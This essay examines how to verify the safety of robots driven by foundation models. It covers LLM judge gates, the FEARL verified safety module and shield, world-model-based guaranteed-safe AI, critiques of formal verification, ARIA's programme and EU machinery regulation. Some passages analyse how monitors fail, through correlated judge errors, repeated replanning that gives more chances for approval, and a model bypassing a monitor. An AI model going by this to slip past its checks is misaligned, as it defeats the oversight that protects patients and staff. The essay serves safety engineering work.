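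Their own design also does not ensure decision safety. The decision gate may rely on language models, which they describe as vulnerable to hallucination and manipulation. They acknowledge that models from different companies may share training data and so make the same mistakes. Suppose the planner proposes a harmful plan in 1 case in 100, and the judge's check also fails in 1 case in 100. If the two failures are independent, a harmful plan gets through in about 1 case in 10,000. If they have a correlation of 0.6, Gottschalk and colleagues' formula gives about 1 in 165, so the judge stops fewer than half of the harmful plans.

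Asking for another plan after each rejection weakens the gate further because, as with the monitor that tested routes one at a time, each new plan is another chance to approve an unsafe one by mistake. Wan and colleagues avoided this by calculating the whole set of approved actions without using the planner's proposals. Engineers can calculate such a set for speeds, but nobody can list every acceptable way to carry out "tidy this room".

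The case for separation is therefore much stronger for physical hazards, where an action gate can provide a guarantee that holds whichever model is in use. For hazards that depend on meaning, a separate check may reduce mistakes, but its value depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the planner.

### Verifying a small part of the policy

A foundation model with billions of parameters is far too large for current verification tools. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, avoid this problem by giving the final choice of action to a much smaller network. Their design, called FEARL, has two parts:

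- The controller is the large model. It processes images and instructions and passes on a short list of numbers, called the context, each between −1 and 1.
- The safety module receives the context and the readings of a few safety sensors, and chooses the action. It has two layers of 32 units each.

A safety requirement for the module has this form:

if the sensor readings are in region R, then for every possible context, the module does not choose an action that is unsafe in R.

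For example, R could contain all the readings with an obstacle just ahead, where driving forward is unsafe. The requirement covers every context, so it applies even if the controller has misread the image or the instruction.

The trained module doesn't meet its requirements for every input. Before deployment, a program divides the possible inputs into boxes and samples points to find boxes where the module behaves safely. These boxes form the certified region, where the robot carries out the module's choice. Elsewhere, a shield, a type of safety filter, checks the choice and replaces it if it is unsafe.

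Corsi and colleagues tested the design in simulation. One of the two indoor robots used SmolVLA, an existing model that turns images and instructions into movements, and the other used a controller built for the task.

| Task | Inputs certified | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
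| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% |

The shield removed every violation and replaced at most 1.13% of actions. But with SmolVLA, it reduced the robot's successful trips by about a seventh, although a larger share of that robot's inputs was certified than in the other indoor test.

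### What did FEARL prove?

The certificate is probabilistic. In the main tests, the target was 99.99% confidence that the module makes unsafe choices in at most 0.5% of the certified region. Corsi and colleagues then prove that, with this confidence,

share of steps with a violation ≤ 0.005 × D × certified share of inputs.

D measures how strongly the robot's inputs concentrate in one part of the input space. If the robot met all inputs equally often, D would be 1. For the indoor robot with the custom controller, the limit would then be 0.005 × 0.789, or about 0.4% of steps.

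Real robots don't meet all inputs equally often. If each of the indoor robot's 11 distance readings stays within half of its range, the inputs fill at most 1/2¹¹ of the input space, so D is at least 2,048. The bound is then about 800%, which gives no information because it is above 100%. It also assumes that the shield never fails outside the certified region. The absence of violations is therefore a test result that the theorem does not explain.

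A second bound limits how much the shield can reduce performance. For the robot with SmolVLA, an episode has up to 500 steps and 8.8% of the inputs are uncertified. Even with D = 1, the bound is 500 × 0.088 = 44 times the highest possible score for an episode, so it is too loose to constrain the drop from 80.1% to 68.2%.

The physical tests are more informative. Corsi and colleagues ran a version of the indoor policy on a Hello Robot Stretch 2, a small wheeled robot with an arm, without retraining it on the robot. Over 18 episodes with the shield, the robot reached its goal 11 times and never collided. Without the shield, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of episodes, or 5 of 18. If the shield made no difference, the chance that all five collisions would occur in the unshielded runs would be about 2%. The collision rate with the shield could still be as high as about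 15%, at 95% confidence.

The unshielded robot collided much more often than in simulation, which supports Kim and colleagues' view that training alone is fragile when conditions change. But Kim and colleagues want a guardrail that shares no training objective with the model it checks, whereas Corsi and colleagues train FEARL's safety module together with the controller in some tests. For a physical requirement, engineers can verify a component after training, so it doesn't have to be trained independently.

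The simulated indoor robot moved at no more than 0.25 m/s, so it could nearly stop within one step. At 2 m/s, the corridor robot may need up to 2.27 m to stop, so a safety module for it would need its speed as an extra input. More importantly, the requirements cover only what the safety sensors measure. For example, Corsi and colleagues note that their method cannot yet express the rule that a glass cup shouldn't stand near the edge of a table.

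### Turning images into facts that software can check

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to express such requirements. The foundation model would translate camera images into explicit facts about objects and their relationships, without controlling the robot directly. Conventional software would then reason about those facts, and a Simplex design would protect the robot while it runs.

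In the hospital, the model might output that a tube connects a drip stand to a patient. A rule could then forbid the robot to push any stand with a tube attached, and engineers could verify the software that applies the rule. This would fill one gap in the occupancy grid, which can't represent the tube. Zheng and colleagues also want the model to be able to output "unknown", so the robot could call a porter when the model can't determine whether a tube is there.

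However, the proof would start from the reported facts, so if the model doesn't report the tube, the rule lets the robot push the stand. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the link between sensor data and concepts is often incomplete in open surroundings. They would use tests to decide how uncertain a report can be before the fallback takes over, but note that thresholds chosen this way are not formal guarantees. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the whole design on a robot.

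### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, apply the same approach to AI in general, including systems more capable than people. They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in such systems, and that developers should provide three things:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
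3. A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The corridor robot's stopping guarantee already has all three components: a world model (the law of motion, with bounds on braking and reaction time), a specification (no collisions), and a verifier (the proof).

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, which is no specification, to Level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. A rule against collisions is at about Level 3, the level for handwritten rules about limited properties. They rank world models on a similar scale. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret is at Level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at Level 3, and one proved consistent with the laws of physics is at Level 4. The world model also has to include every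 future effect that matters to the specification. In the tea example, that could include who the patients are, what they may drink and what the nurse meant.

### Can anyone model people well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers used formal methods to check the Perseverance Mars lander's software for bugs, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

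Dickson considers people an even harder problem. He argues that a strong guarantee against harm would require precise models of human bodies and minds, and the data to set them up. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already suggested that the world model could list a range of things a person might do, without giving their probabilities, instead of modeling people precisely. The verifier then has to check every listed action. Mitsch and colleagues' proof of passive safety works this way. It assumes only that people have a known top speed, and a brain map would not make it more valid. So Dickson's objection is too strong when applied to collisions.

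It is more convincing for the tea. The wrong patient may drink it, and a nurse may not notice the mistake. If the verifier has to allow for both happening together, the robot can deliver tea only when it is certain it has the right patient. Allowing delivery with less certainty would require a world model with reliable figures for how often people notice such mistakes, and these figures may change as staff get used to the robot.

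The hospital could ask a narrower question, such as whether the number on a wristband matches the order. The robot would release the cup only after scanning a matching wristband. Ordinary software can check this without a model of the patient's mind. A reader of Dickson's essay made a similar point about machines that make DNA. Dickson had objected that nobody can simulate what a piece of DNA would do to a human body, but the proposal he was criticising also included the narrower goal of preventing a machine from making certain pathogens. Narrower questions leave things out, though. The wristband check doesn't detect an error in the order or stop the patient from passing the tea to someone else.

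Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, makes a different objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather developers study possible threats directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage, since the hospital can check whether its brakes deliver 1.2 m/s² only if someone has written the number down. An explicit assumption can still be false, though. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that a verifier can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Test stops can help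 to estimate ε for braking, but it is hard to say what a representative test would be for the meaning of a nurse's instruction.

They also reply that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. That may be true of the advanced systems they worry about most, but a delivery robot can hurt someone because it predicts badly.

### ARIA's change of direction

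The largest practical test of these ideas on robots may now be delayed. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally planned to use AI in physical systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Dalrymple led the programme and is now its technical adviser. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped the selection process for one of the programme's three parts. It also widened the part that builds mathematical tools, from controlling physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification.

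According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has also cancelled a planned second call for applications in physical systems, but first-phase projects will run to their scheduled end. The programme now concentrates on tools that help AI agents write formal proofs, and on cybersecurity, where it is funding eight projects with £22 million. ARIA says AI advanced faster than it had expected. Its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program without help, a task estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

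ARIA still lists electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials as possible applications, and it does not say that guarantees for physical systems proved impossible. But software is easier to start with, because all the code is available and its rules are written down. A proof that a program has no security flaw wouldn't show whether anyone can write an adequate world model of a hospital ward.

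### What do the rules allow?

Larsen, Ali and colleagues (2024) state in *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations* that the EU's machinery directive makes it illegal to use a robot with any learned element in its control system, which they consider too strict. Their project, RoboSAPIENS, aims to show that developers can sometimes provide enough evidence of safety. Before changing its own behaviour, a robot would test the change in simulation, and a separate checker would then decide whether to allow it. The article describes plans, so it doesn't show that certifiers would accept this evidence. Its account of the law is also a single sentence by engineers who want the rule relaxed.

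The EU adopted a Machinery Regulation in 2023 to replace the directive from January 2027. As adopted, it doesn't ban learned safety functions, but it requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", so the manufacturer can't approve them alone. It is less clear from this wording whether a network that stops learning before it is sold, like FEARL's safety module, counts as self-evolving.

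This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions. If a conventional scanner, monitor and brake prevent the corridor robot from colliding with anything, the foundation model can choose the route without being part of the safety function. The hospital would still need evidence that the model can't bypass the monitor.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025, but it doesn't cover service robots such as the corridor robot. Kim and colleagues class robot safety standards as protection for action safety, which doesn't include decisions such as who gets the tea. Even if the robot met such a standard, the hospital would have to write its own delivery rule, such as requiring a wristband scan, and test whether staff and patients could bypass it.
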